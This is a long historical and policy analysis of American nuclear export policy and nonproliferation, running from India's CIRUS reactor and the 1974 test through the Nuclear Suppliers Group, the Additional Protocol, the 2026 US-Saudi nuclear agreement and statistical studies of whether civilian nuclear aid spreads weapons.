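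By January 1981 the United States had about two-thirds of the world's enrichment capacity, and Eurodif and Urenco together had nearly one-third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel*. These shares must be approximate, because they add up to nearly 100 per cent and the newspaper also gave the Soviet Union 7 per cent. Three West German utilities had just moved a large contract from the United States to Urenco.

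The shortage of 1974 had meanwhile become a glut. American orders for new reactors stopped after 1978, and programmes in other countries slowed. Montange reports that in 1985 plants serving the non-communist world could produce 41.5 million units a year, while customers needed about 22 million. If Washington refused to sell a customer fuel, the customer could usually find another seller.

### CIRUS and the Indian test

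The United States never had leverage through fuel supply over India's most important reactor, CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay near Bombay, because it ran on natural uranium and did not need American fuel. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, and the United States agreed to provide heavy water as the moderator. The American advantage in supplying heavy water was mainly one of timing. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) cites American analysts who thought that India might have bought it elsewhere if it had not needed it so early.

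The heavy water contract dates from March 1960. Its main condition, which the State Department (1970) quoted in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi, limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The clause left open whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. It plausibly could, because American scientists had spent years studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours.

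India produced its first separated plutonium in 1964 at the Trombay reprocessing plant. According to Gheorghe's footnote, an American firm, Vitro International, was responsible for variations in the plant's design and apparently needed no government licence for this work. Gheorghe goes further than this evidence when she describes the plant as supplied by the United States. France had published the basic chemistry in 1955, so India did not have to learn it from the United States.

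By September 1970 American officials suspected that India might be planning a nuclear explosion. They held that nobody could tell a peaceful explosive from a weapon, and on 16 November they told India in writing that using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in any explosive would break the terms of the heavy water sale. According to Firstpost, Indian officials replied that they did not intend to make weapons but had wide scope to use the technology for peaceful purposes.

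India exploded a plutonium device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The same day, an American diplomat named Schneider reviewed the record for his ambassador in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). He wrote that if the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, as he assumed, the United States had "a problem" with the Indian government, which read the agreement differently. He did not accuse India of deceit, since its officials had said openly that they were studying such explosions. He also cited a Canadian regulator's 1972 opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) confirms that the plutonium came from CIRUS fuel.

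American officials disagreed about how strongly to protest. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* argued that other countries close to building a bomb were watching, and that silence would make the 1970 warning look empty. But it advised waiting until India had given assurances about Tarapur, the American-built power station whose fuel was also producing plutonium.

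India lost much of the foreign technical help for its civilian programme because of the test, according to the National Security Archive. An explicit ban on explosives in the 1960 contract would have removed India's legal defence, and inspectors at CIRUS might have given earlier warning. But Canada and the United States might have lost the sale if they had asked for a ban or inspections.

### Selling the plants that make bomb material

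After 1974 the main worry was no longer reactors but enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can turn a civilian programme into a source of bomb material and which several suppliers were now offering. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil an enrichment process called the separation nozzle, which forces uranium gas around a tight curve so that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. The two countries planned a demonstration plant first and a commercial one later. The deal also covered power reactors and reprocessing. Brazil had been among the countries asking for American fuel when the AEC ran out of capacity, which probably made a plant of its own more attractive.

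France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea's interest in a bomb grew after 1969, when the Nixon administration told Asian allies to do more for their own defence and began reducing American forces overseas. According to Gheorghe, President Park Chung-hee's government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for the reprocessing plant. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

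Washington pressed the South Korean, French and Canadian governments. It suggested a multinational reprocessing centre to South Korea, but saw that this gave the Koreans another offer to bargain with. It then persuaded France to agree to withdraw if somebody compensated it for the lost sale. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States told South Korea that it would cut off loans for American reactors and end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

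Without a monopoly, the United States could still put pressure on buyers. It could not prevent France from making a reprocessing plant, but South Korea depended on American loans, reactors and troops. Pakistan depended on Washington much less. France eventually ended the Pakistani contract in 1978, but by then Pakistan was pursuing the bomb through enrichment instead. Its centrifuges came from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands without an export licence. He had worked there for a subcontractor of Urenco, part of the new European industry that had given customers another source of fuel.

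Suppliers responded differently to American pressure. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026) compares the exports of France, Canada and West Germany between 1968 and 1978. It finds that Canada moved firmly towards restraint after the Indian test, while French attitudes proved resilient and West German ones more fragile. Canada had the most direct reason to change, since a reactor it had supplied made the plutonium for the test.

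### The London guidelines

A group of supplier countries, the Zangger Committee, had been working out since the early 1970s which exports should require safeguards under the NPT. But France had not signed the treaty and did not belong to the committee, so it could sell what the others had agreed to restrict.

In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London as what became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France and West Germany had not wanted to join, and Gheorghe reports that both Washington and Moscow pressed them. The members settled their guidelines in January 1976. Buyers would have to accept IAEA safeguards on the items they bought and promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive, which addressed India's argument about peaceful explosions. The guidelines also called for restraint in selling enrichment and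 reprocessing plants.

The suppliers did not make inspection of a buyer's whole nuclear programme a condition of sale until after 1991. Before then, a country could still buy a reactor from one of them while running other plants that no inspector had ever seen.

A French sale to Romania shows how much the guidelines still allowed. In 1978 a French company sold Romania hot cells, shielded chambers in which workers can separate plutonium from used fuel. It offered a better price and less intrusive inspection than its American competitor. Romania had signed the NPT, but its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. In 1985 Romanian scientists used the hot cells to extract plutonium.

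### When suppliers compete and when they cooperate

Gheorghe explains the London group with a theory of the nuclear market in which suppliers compete for a limited number of orders, so a buyer can play them off against one another. This becomes much easier as the number of suppliers grows. A buyer that wants bids from four suppliers has one possible group to choose from if only four exist, but 210 if there are ten.

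Competition among suppliers helps a country that wants a bomb. The country can get a lower price, which leaves more money for weapons work, or a bigger reactor, which makes more plutonium. A supplier that fears losing the order may also require weaker safeguards. The buyer does not need to hold an open contest, because the supplier knows the buyer has other options.

India in the 1950s is her main example. Homi Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955 while the Americans were trying to arrange a research reactor near Bombay. India let the Americans wonder what the Soviets had offered. It also let Britain know that other countries were interested. One British official had complained of "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided the design for India's first research reactor.

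Gheorghe argues that great powers usually want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and can do so best by organising the suppliers into a cartel. Members promise not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants and to demand inspection for everything else. Because exceptions need unanimous consent, a buyer gains little by moving from one member to the next. Whether the great powers can run such a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intensely they compete for security:

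| Great powers | Rivalry | Predicted control of the market | Predicted spread of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| several | intense | very weak | sharp rise |
| two | intense | weak | steep growth |
| several | mild | limited | moderate rise |
| two | mild | strong | slowdown |
| one | none | very strong | levels off |

To test the theory, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, a period when she considers superpower rivalry to have been intense. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, when she considers it to have been mild. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave them up.

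The count fits Gheorghe's predictions, but the history behind it fits them less well. Washington and Moscow wrote the NPT together in 1967 and 1968, in the middle of what she classes as a period of intense rivalry. They kept working together in the suppliers' group during the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. Gheorghe herself quotes the analyst Mark Hibbs as saying they cooperated there "without interruption" throughout the Cold War. Their shared dislike of new nuclear powers seems to have mattered more than how well they got along.

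Falling demand could also account for part of the decline in nuclear trade that she attributes to the cartel. According to Fischer, demand for new power stations dropped sharply in most Western countries by the early 1980s and almost disappeared after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Because enriched uranium was plentiful, fewer countries had a commercial reason to buy an enrichment plant. The best evidence that pressure mattered comes from South Korea, which had already found a willing seller. But the United States relied mainly on direct threats to its ally, and the Koreans were backing down in the same month that the suppliers adopted their guidelines.

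The theory is more useful for explaining why Washington needed the group at all. Once the United States was no longer the only seller, a buyer facing strict American terms might order from France or West Germany instead.

### Congress demands more

Congress nevertheless went further than the London guidelines with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. After a grace period, the act required a country without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities before it could receive American reactors or fuel.

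The Act also set stricter terms for agreements for cooperation. Safeguards on American supplies had to continue even if the agreement ended, which Israel's 1955 agreement had not addressed. The customer had to rule out nuclear explosives of every kind and get American consent to reprocess fuel that came from the United States or had been used in an American-supplied reactor.

The president had to ask existing partners to accept these terms. The answers varied widely:

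| Partner | Response |
|---|---|
| Australia and Canada | signed new terms in 1979 and 1980 |
| Sweden and Norway | new agreements took effect in 1984 |
| Japan | new agreement took effect in 1988, with long-term consent to reprocessing |
| Euratom | refused the terms until 1995 |
| India | never accepted inspection of its whole programme |

Australia and Canada exported large amounts of uranium under strict conditions of their own, so the new terms suited them. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons had already put all their civilian material under safeguards, but they objected to the American veto over reprocessing because they considered reprocessing a matter for their own energy policy. The Act let exports to Euratom continue if Euratom agreed to talks, and from 1980 presidents renewed this exemption every year. Western Europe had its own enrichment plants by then, so a cut-off would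 have hurt American sellers as well as European buyers.

India's refusal led to a public dispute in Washington. The United States had committed to supplying Tarapur with fuel until 1993, according to ThePrint, but the Act now forbade the shipments unless India opened its other plants to inspectors. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, voted 5 to 0 against sending 38 tons of fuel, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Proliferation* (1980).

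Carter overruled the commission. In his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he pointed to the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and said the United States had to strengthen its relations with countries in the region. He lost in the House of Representatives and in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to TIME's *Carter Pulls One Out*. But both houses had to vote against the sale to stop it, and on 24 September the full Senate supported him 48 to 46. Carter had telephoned several wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

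The administration had already been looking for a way to stop supplying Tarapur's fuel. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* reports that by late 1979 the administration had settled on France as a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. France took over in 1982, and the IAEA kept inspecting Tarapur, which was important because the original safeguards covered only the American fuel. But India kept its other plants closed to inspectors, and with a second supplier, it did not have to choose between fuel and the option of building nuclear weapons.

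The argument then moved to spare parts. In August 1983, nine senators introduced *Senate Resolution 198* (U.S. Senate, 1983) in response to an urgent Indian request for reactor components for Tarapur. After 28 years, the United States changed its rule, although India had kept its weapons. In 2006, both houses of Congress passed bills to allow nuclear cooperation with India. Cooperation required waivers of several sections of the Atomic Energy Act (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and critics objected that imported uranium would free India's own supply for weapons.

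### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq showed that inspecting a country's whole programme, as all these conditions required, might not reveal an attempt to build a bomb. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. IAEA teams discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered. One method used large magnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and later declassified most of the information about it.

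The earlier inspections had met the requirements of the 1971 rules, but inspectors could not learn from Iraq's accounts about material that Iraq had left out of them. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection only if it had a reason to suspect a particular place.

North Korea soon became the second country that the IAEA caught violating its safeguards agreement. In 1992, laboratory analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had reported. In February 1993, American officials showed the Board of Governors satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. The American advantage in this case was in intelligence, since no other member could have shown the Board such pictures. Their use helped establish that inspectors could act on information from governments.

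### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA first made changes that it believed existing agreements allowed, such as taking swabs from surfaces in plants it already inspected. A few particles of dust can reveal whether someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium nearby. A committee open to all members then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it has to disclose much more than its nuclear material:

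| | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the country reports | nuclear material and the plants that hold it | also uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, all buildings on nuclear sites, and the making and export of equipment such as centrifuges |
| Where inspectors can go | agreed strategic points on routine visits | any place on a nuclear site and other declared locations, with environmental sampling possible elsewhere |
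| Normal notice | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |

The purpose is to make a secret programme harder to hide. A country that leaves an enrichment plant out of its accounts still has to explain the imports, the research and the factory that makes the centrifuges. Inspectors can compare these reports with satellite pictures, trade records and intelligence, and then visit a building to settle a question.

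The IAEA secretariat under Hans Blix and the United States were among the strongest supporters of the new powers. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, including Germany and Japan, worried about costs and commercial secrets, much as they had in the 1960s. They also disliked taking on another duty that the nuclear powers did not fully share. The final text let a country shield sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as inspectors could still answer their question. The five nuclear powers promised to accept parts of the protocol.

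Governments did not settle whether the IAEA already had the right to search for undeclared material. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, disputes the view of Laura Rockwood, the IAEA's former chief safeguards lawyer, and cites a history of the talks by Brookhaven researchers. That history says members discussed the question little, because they either wanted explicit new powers or were prepared to assume that the IAEA needed them. A long legal argument might have ended without an answer. The Brookhaven history only partly supports the blog's position, because it shows that governments left the question open.

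Each country therefore chooses whether to accept the protocol. At the same time, Gheorghe reports, the suppliers agreed under American pressure to require inspection of a buyer's whole programme for new sales, to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to control more kinds of equipment that also have ordinary industrial uses. The inspection requirement brought the suppliers' common rule up to the standard Congress had set alone in 1978.

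The protocol had an early success in South Korea. In 2004, soon after it took effect there, the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier.

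## Do the rules still hold now that the United States exports few reactors?

The rules mostly still hold. Nearly every country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons accepts inspection of its whole civilian programme. Russia and China, now major exporters, have agreed to require such inspection of their customers. But the United States has become less able to get stricter terms, and lately less willing to insist on them. In July 2026 it signed an agreement that could lead to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, which refuses the Additional Protocol.

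### Who sells reactors and fuel now

The United States had about two-thirds of the world's enrichment capacity in 1981. By the early 2020s American-owned companies had hardly any. Russia had about 44 per cent, the European company Urenco 29 per cent, China 15 per cent and France 12 per cent. Urenco's share included a plant in New Mexico that did most of the enrichment in the United States. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the Saudi agreement, notes that the United States now has trouble meeting its own need for enriched uranium.

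Russia was also building more power reactors abroad than all its competitors combined, including plants in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. South Korea had sold four reactors to the United Arab Emirates, France was building reactors in Britain, and China had exported power reactors only to Pakistan. Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two large reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but not from any American company.

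In *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, Brennan (2025) attributes the Russian and Chinese gains to state finance and quick decisions. Russia also takes back used fuel, so its customers do not have to store it. American suppliers have suffered from weak demand at home, a shrinking workforce, little government help with exports and slow negotiations over agreements for cooperation. Brennan fears that a country with few nuclear exports will have little influence over its customers' decisions about weapons.

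Russia seems to have won its customers mainly with money and convenience. None of the advantages on Brennan's list is a weaker inspection requirement. Taking back used fuel makes it harder for a customer to build up plutonium, which is why the first American research agreements required it.

### What Russia and China require of their customers

Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines call for comprehensive safeguards in any country without nuclear weapons that buys a reactor. In 2011 the group added that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have the Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", be carrying out suitable safeguards with the IAEA, such as a regional accounting system.

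The guidelines are not legally binding, and the largest exceptions so far have involved India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. China has kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before it joined the group in 2004. Most other members doubted this. In 2008 the group exempted India at American request, and Russia has sold reactors there. The IAEA inspects the imported reactors in both countries, but only under the older item-specific rules.

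The record on enrichment is better. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment or reprocessing technology, although both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Commercial interest may explain this as well as the guidelines do. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, prefers to sell a reactor with a lifetime supply of fuel, which a customer that enriched its own uranium would not need.

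### How many countries accept inspection

All but a few of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states have comprehensive safeguards in force. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but 144 states and Euratom have ratified it. According to APLN (2026), a network of former officials and experts in the Asia-Pacific, 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states that have nuclear facilities have accepted it.

The United States pressed for the Protocol for decades, but it cannot have obtained all these ratifications by withholding reactors, because few of the countries were buying American ones. Most already had comprehensive safeguards and no secret programme to protect, so the Protocol mainly meant extra paperwork and some visits for them.

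The total also doesn't show where the gaps are. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt and Syria have all stayed out, so the IAEA has its weakest powers in a region where governments openly suspect one another of wanting nuclear weapons.

Iran applied the Protocol from 2016, under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in 2026. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the 2025 attacks began. That uranium contained roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb.

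Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged plants, but for the rest of that year they could not check the bombed sites or the highly enriched uranium. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association still expected the accounting for Iran's material to be uncertain. The uranium may be under rubble or in an unknown place, where inspectors cannot measure it.

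Iran was still legally bound to accept inspection. The difficulty was getting it to comply, the problem Congressman Hosmer had raised in 1964. Bombing destroyed equipment but also made the nuclear material harder to locate.

### What the Emirates agreed to in 2009

In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, which neither the NPT nor American law required it to do. American officials and members of Congress came to call this commitment the "gold standard", and many also use the term to include the Additional Protocol.

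The Emirates then bought its reactors from South Korea. The design was derived from American technology, so the sale still needed American cooperation. This gave Washington some leverage from reactors it had developed decades earlier. The Emirates also wanted to reassure its neighbours and suppliers about its first nuclear programme, and it gave up nothing it already had.

This renunciation may not be permanent, because one clause lets the Emirates ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets better terms from the United States.

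### What the Saudi agreement allows

Talks with Saudi Arabia took more than a decade, mainly because the kingdom would not give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. The Saudi Gazette reported that the Saudi delegate told a 2025 meeting of NPT members, "We reject additional conditions outside the framework of the NPT." A more specific worry, according to Just Security, is that inspectors could demand to enter sensitive government or cultural sites.

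The two energy ministers signed the 30-year agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, which quotes the text, the two governments would begin a two-year study of uranium enrichment and conversion, the chemical step before enrichment, as soon as the agreement takes effect. Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments then agreed in writing. The limit would be 5 per cent uranium-235 at first, and could rise to 20 per cent after a further study.

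The United States would not share certain secret data, including centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never saw the machines. This would be the first time the United States had supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

Two side letters remain confidential. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. If the report is right, the agreement would delay a Saudi enrichment programme but not rule one out.

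### Why 5 and 20 per cent matter

Both limits are well below the 90 per cent typical of bombs, but most of the enrichment work comes early, when the plant removes the most uranium-238. The table gives the separative work units needed for each kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, assuming the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste.

| Enrichment | Units per kilogram of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90 per cent |
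|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 144 | about two-thirds |
| 20 per cent | 192 | about nine-tenths |
| 90 per cent | 214 | all |

Producing the IAEA's threshold amount of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 units, at 214 units a kilogram. A plant able to fuel one large power reactor produces around 100,000 units a year, enough for about 18 such amounts. Starting with a stock of uranium already enriched to 5 per cent, that plant would need about six days to produce the first 25 kilograms, or about two days if the stock were at 20 per cent. These figures leave out the time needed to reconnect the machines, which could be much longer.

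Inspectors would probably notice if a declared plant made this switch, but other governments would have little time to respond. A country could also use what it had learned from the plant to build a smaller one in secret.

### Inspection at "covered sites"

Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the agreement before any nuclear cooperation starts. Saudi Arabia would list the "covered sites" where joint work takes place, describe every building on them, report relevant imports and exports, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. Saudi Arabia would have 180 days to provide this information and would update it every year.

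Much of this resembles the Protocol, including the short notice for visits. The main difference is in where the powers apply:

| | Additional Protocol | Saudi arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits | any declared nuclear site | covered sites |
| Uranium mines and mills | included | apparently left out if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Centrifuge research without uranium | included | only if it is part of the joint work |
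| Environmental sampling | particular places and wide areas | particular places |
| Suspected undeclared sites | the IAEA can request access | no clear right; the two governments consult the IAEA |

*Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the Protocol the "ideal setup" but said the new powers would be "very, very similar" for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing. The bilateral text supports him on covered sites, but the Protocol's main purpose was to help find undeclared sites.

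Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement does let the IAEA ask for a special inspection elsewhere. The IAEA has rarely asked for one, and North Korea refused when asked. Saudi Arabia has also been slow to cooperate in the past. Until 2024, it used a reduced form of safeguards meant for countries with almost no nuclear material.

The arrangement could also conflict with the suppliers' guidelines of 2011. The guidelines allow an alternative to the Protocol, and Washington could argue that safeguards approved by the Board satisfy it. But that alternative was for buyers that were on their way to adopting the Protocol or already in a regional system, and Saudi Arabia fits neither description.

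Section 101 of the Arms Export Control Act is a further obstacle to any enrichment plant. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), supplying the equipment would trigger a cutoff of American aid unless the plant were under multilateral auspices and management. IAEA inspection might count as multilateral auspices, but the Bulletin thinks multilateral management would be harder to claim.

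### The review in Congress

The 1978 Act already required Saudi Arabia to accept comprehensive safeguards. A defence law for 2020 in effect also requires the Additional Protocol for new agreements, unless the president sends Congress a report explaining why an agreement lacks it. President Donald Trump's administration sent that report in November 2025. Marco Rubio, who helped present the agreement as secretary of state, had earlier co-sponsored a Senate bill with Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Protocol and renounce enrichment.

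Trump submitted the agreement on 24 August 2026, starting a review of 90 days of congressional session. The agreement can then take effect unless both houses pass a joint resolution to stop it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents would probably need two-thirds of each house. In 1980 a simple majority in both houses would have been enough to block Carter's fuel shipment to India.

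On 23 July Trump added a condition, writing that approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text he sent to Congress does not contain this condition.

Markey and another Democratic senator, Jeff Merkley, introduced a resolution to block the agreement. On 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days, according to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), but the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses while Republicans controlled them. Democrats won both houses in November but do not take control until January, when the agreement will probably already be in force. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a research institute on the Gulf states, predicted that the agreement would take effect later in December but said the next Congress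 could make it difficult to carry out. Congress could, for example, attach conditions to export licences, as it once did for China.

### Commerce, influence and rivals

The administration's case is partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports, well-paid jobs and a partnership worth billions of dollars. Reuters reports that the plan is to build Westinghouse AP1000 reactors for tens of billions of dollars.

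The sales are less certain than this suggests. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can add foreign companies to the list. In a brief of 30 November urging senators to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association cites reporting that one side letter lets the kingdom choose a foreign company with better terms. Russian and South Korean reactors are likely to be cheaper and quicker to build. President George W. Bush's administration also predicted reactor sales when it negotiated its agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that agreement became final in 2008. Some of the profit from Saudi orders would also go abroad, because Westinghouse belongs to two Canadian-based companies.

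The argument about influence is more persuasive. If Saudi Arabia bought its reactors from Russia or China, the IAEA would have only its comprehensive safeguards there. Under the American agreement, inspectors would get extra powers at the joint sites, and Washington would have a say in whether enrichment went ahead. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) favours accepting the agreement and working to reduce its risks. But the extra inspections would not cover plants that Saudi Arabia built alone or with another supplier, and Washington's say over enrichment might last only ten years.

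Officials also argue that refusing would help rivals. In its report to Congress, quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, the administration complained that competitors had exploited "inaction and indecision." John Hall made much the same argument for Atoms for Peace in 1956. As in his time, the argument works well for reactors, which four other countries were ready to sell to Saudi Arabia. It is much weaker for enrichment, which none of the four is known to have offered.

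Opponents worry most about Saudi intentions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In its assessment, the administration calls such remarks "concerning" but gives weight to the kingdom's repeated support for the NPT. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has a weapons programme. Opponents also ask how Americans would protect an enrichment plant if the Saudi government seized it or a war reached it. Yemen's Houthi movement has already attacked Saudi infrastructure.

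Iran has long objected to restrictions that other countries do not face. Trump has reportedly sought a 15-to-20-year suspension of Iranian enrichment, which will be harder to get if a rival across the Gulf may start enriching much sooner. In that case, it will also be harder to persuade Iran to return to the Additional Protocol.

### Lost leverage or a change of policy?

The decline of American exports may explain the Saudi terms. Saudi Arabia had other bidders and could wait, and after ten years of refusal it got most of what it wanted. The United States would have been in a much stronger position if it had still been the only large seller of reactor fuel.

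The United States was already a minor exporter of reactors in 2009, when the Emirates accepted the strictest terms any customer had agreed to. The Emirates wanted reactors and a reputation for restraint, while Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the option of enrichment as long as Iran had it. In 1963, when the United States had far more to sell, it still settled for inspecting only the fuel at India's Tarapur plant.

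Washington could also have refused to sign, as earlier administrations did, and relied on the suppliers' guidelines to discourage anyone else from selling an enrichment plant. According to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, the United States has agreements for cooperation with 51 countries that have the Additional Protocol in force and only two that do not. Competition in reactors can explain why it did not get Saudi Arabia to accept the Protocol, but the administration's wish for a commercial and political partnership with the kingdom better explains the possible offer of enrichment technology.

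The agreement leaves international rules in place. Saudi Arabia would still have comprehensive safeguards, and other countries' Protocols would stay in force. But the 2011 condition on enrichment sales works only if suppliers choose to follow it. If the United States, which pushed for that condition, supplies enrichment technology without requiring the Protocol, Russia or China could cite the sale when a partner of theirs asks for the same terms. The Emirates could invoke its clause on better terms even sooner, before anyone builds a plant.

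## Did sharing nuclear technology slow or speed the spread of weapons?

Sharing nuclear technology probably both slowed and sped the spread of weapons, depending on what was shared. American research reactors and training gave several later weapons programmes some of their first scientists and equipment. American fuel for power stations gave Washington a way to press other governments to stop weapons work, most clearly in Taiwan. Countries that got the bomb with foreign help relied mainly on enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs, which the United States generally refused to sell.

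### The charge and the defence

A civilian programme trains physicists, chemists and engineers whose skills carry over to weapons work, and its reactors make plutonium. Scientists in its laboratories may come to want a weapons programme for the money and prestige. A civilian programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy equipment that would otherwise look suspicious. Article IV of the NPT guarantees members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Iran has cited it to justify enrichment. Critics add that a country that already has the skills needs less provocation to build a bomb, because building one costs it less.

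An early American defence of sharing nuclear technology appears in a 1957 National Security Council report, which predicted that American pre-eminence in peaceful uses would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), develops this into a theory that energy programmes restrain the spread of weapons in two ways. First, other governments are more likely to notice weapons work, because a country building power stations buys from foreign firms, puts up large buildings that satellites can see and usually has to admit inspectors. Second, most countries with nuclear power depend on foreign suppliers and have something to lose if they are cut off. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor.

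Both accounts can be true of the same country. Three political scientists have tried to measure which effect is larger, and their answers differ partly because they counted different kinds of help.

### Agreements, bomb plants and power stations

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The link held even for help suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or building a research reactor. His short histories of India and Pakistan supported the statistics, and he advised suppliers to reconsider such aid.

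However, signing an agreement is not the same as receiving aid. Turkey waited almost seven years for its reactor. Miller counts more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. The number of agreements a government signed may therefore measure its interest in nuclear technology as much as the help it got.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to the article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, to which Fuhrmann also contributed. Matthew Kroenig, one of the four respondents, had already obtained results that are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's.

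In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) distinguished reactors from "sensitive assistance": help with weapon design, a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or help in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, he estimated that a country's chance of getting its first bomb in a given year rose about eightfold after such assistance, allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and form of government. His standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 2 to 28 times, so the direction is much more certain than the size. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, the chance rose about fourfold.

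Kroenig also tested whether help with building research or power reactors affected a country's chances of getting the bomb. Countries that had received such help were, if anything, less likely to get it. He suggested that the NPT's bargain, in which governments give up weapons in return for civilian technology, might be working.

Kroenig's main result depends on very few countries. Nine countries got the bomb in the period he studies, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. The result holds if he removes any one of these three but disappears if he removes any two. It is also uncertain what counts as sensitive help. Kroenig includes hot cells for reprocessing, but his list of twelve recipients leaves out the French sale to Romania. The United States is not among the suppliers on the list, which are the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Germany, China and Pakistan.

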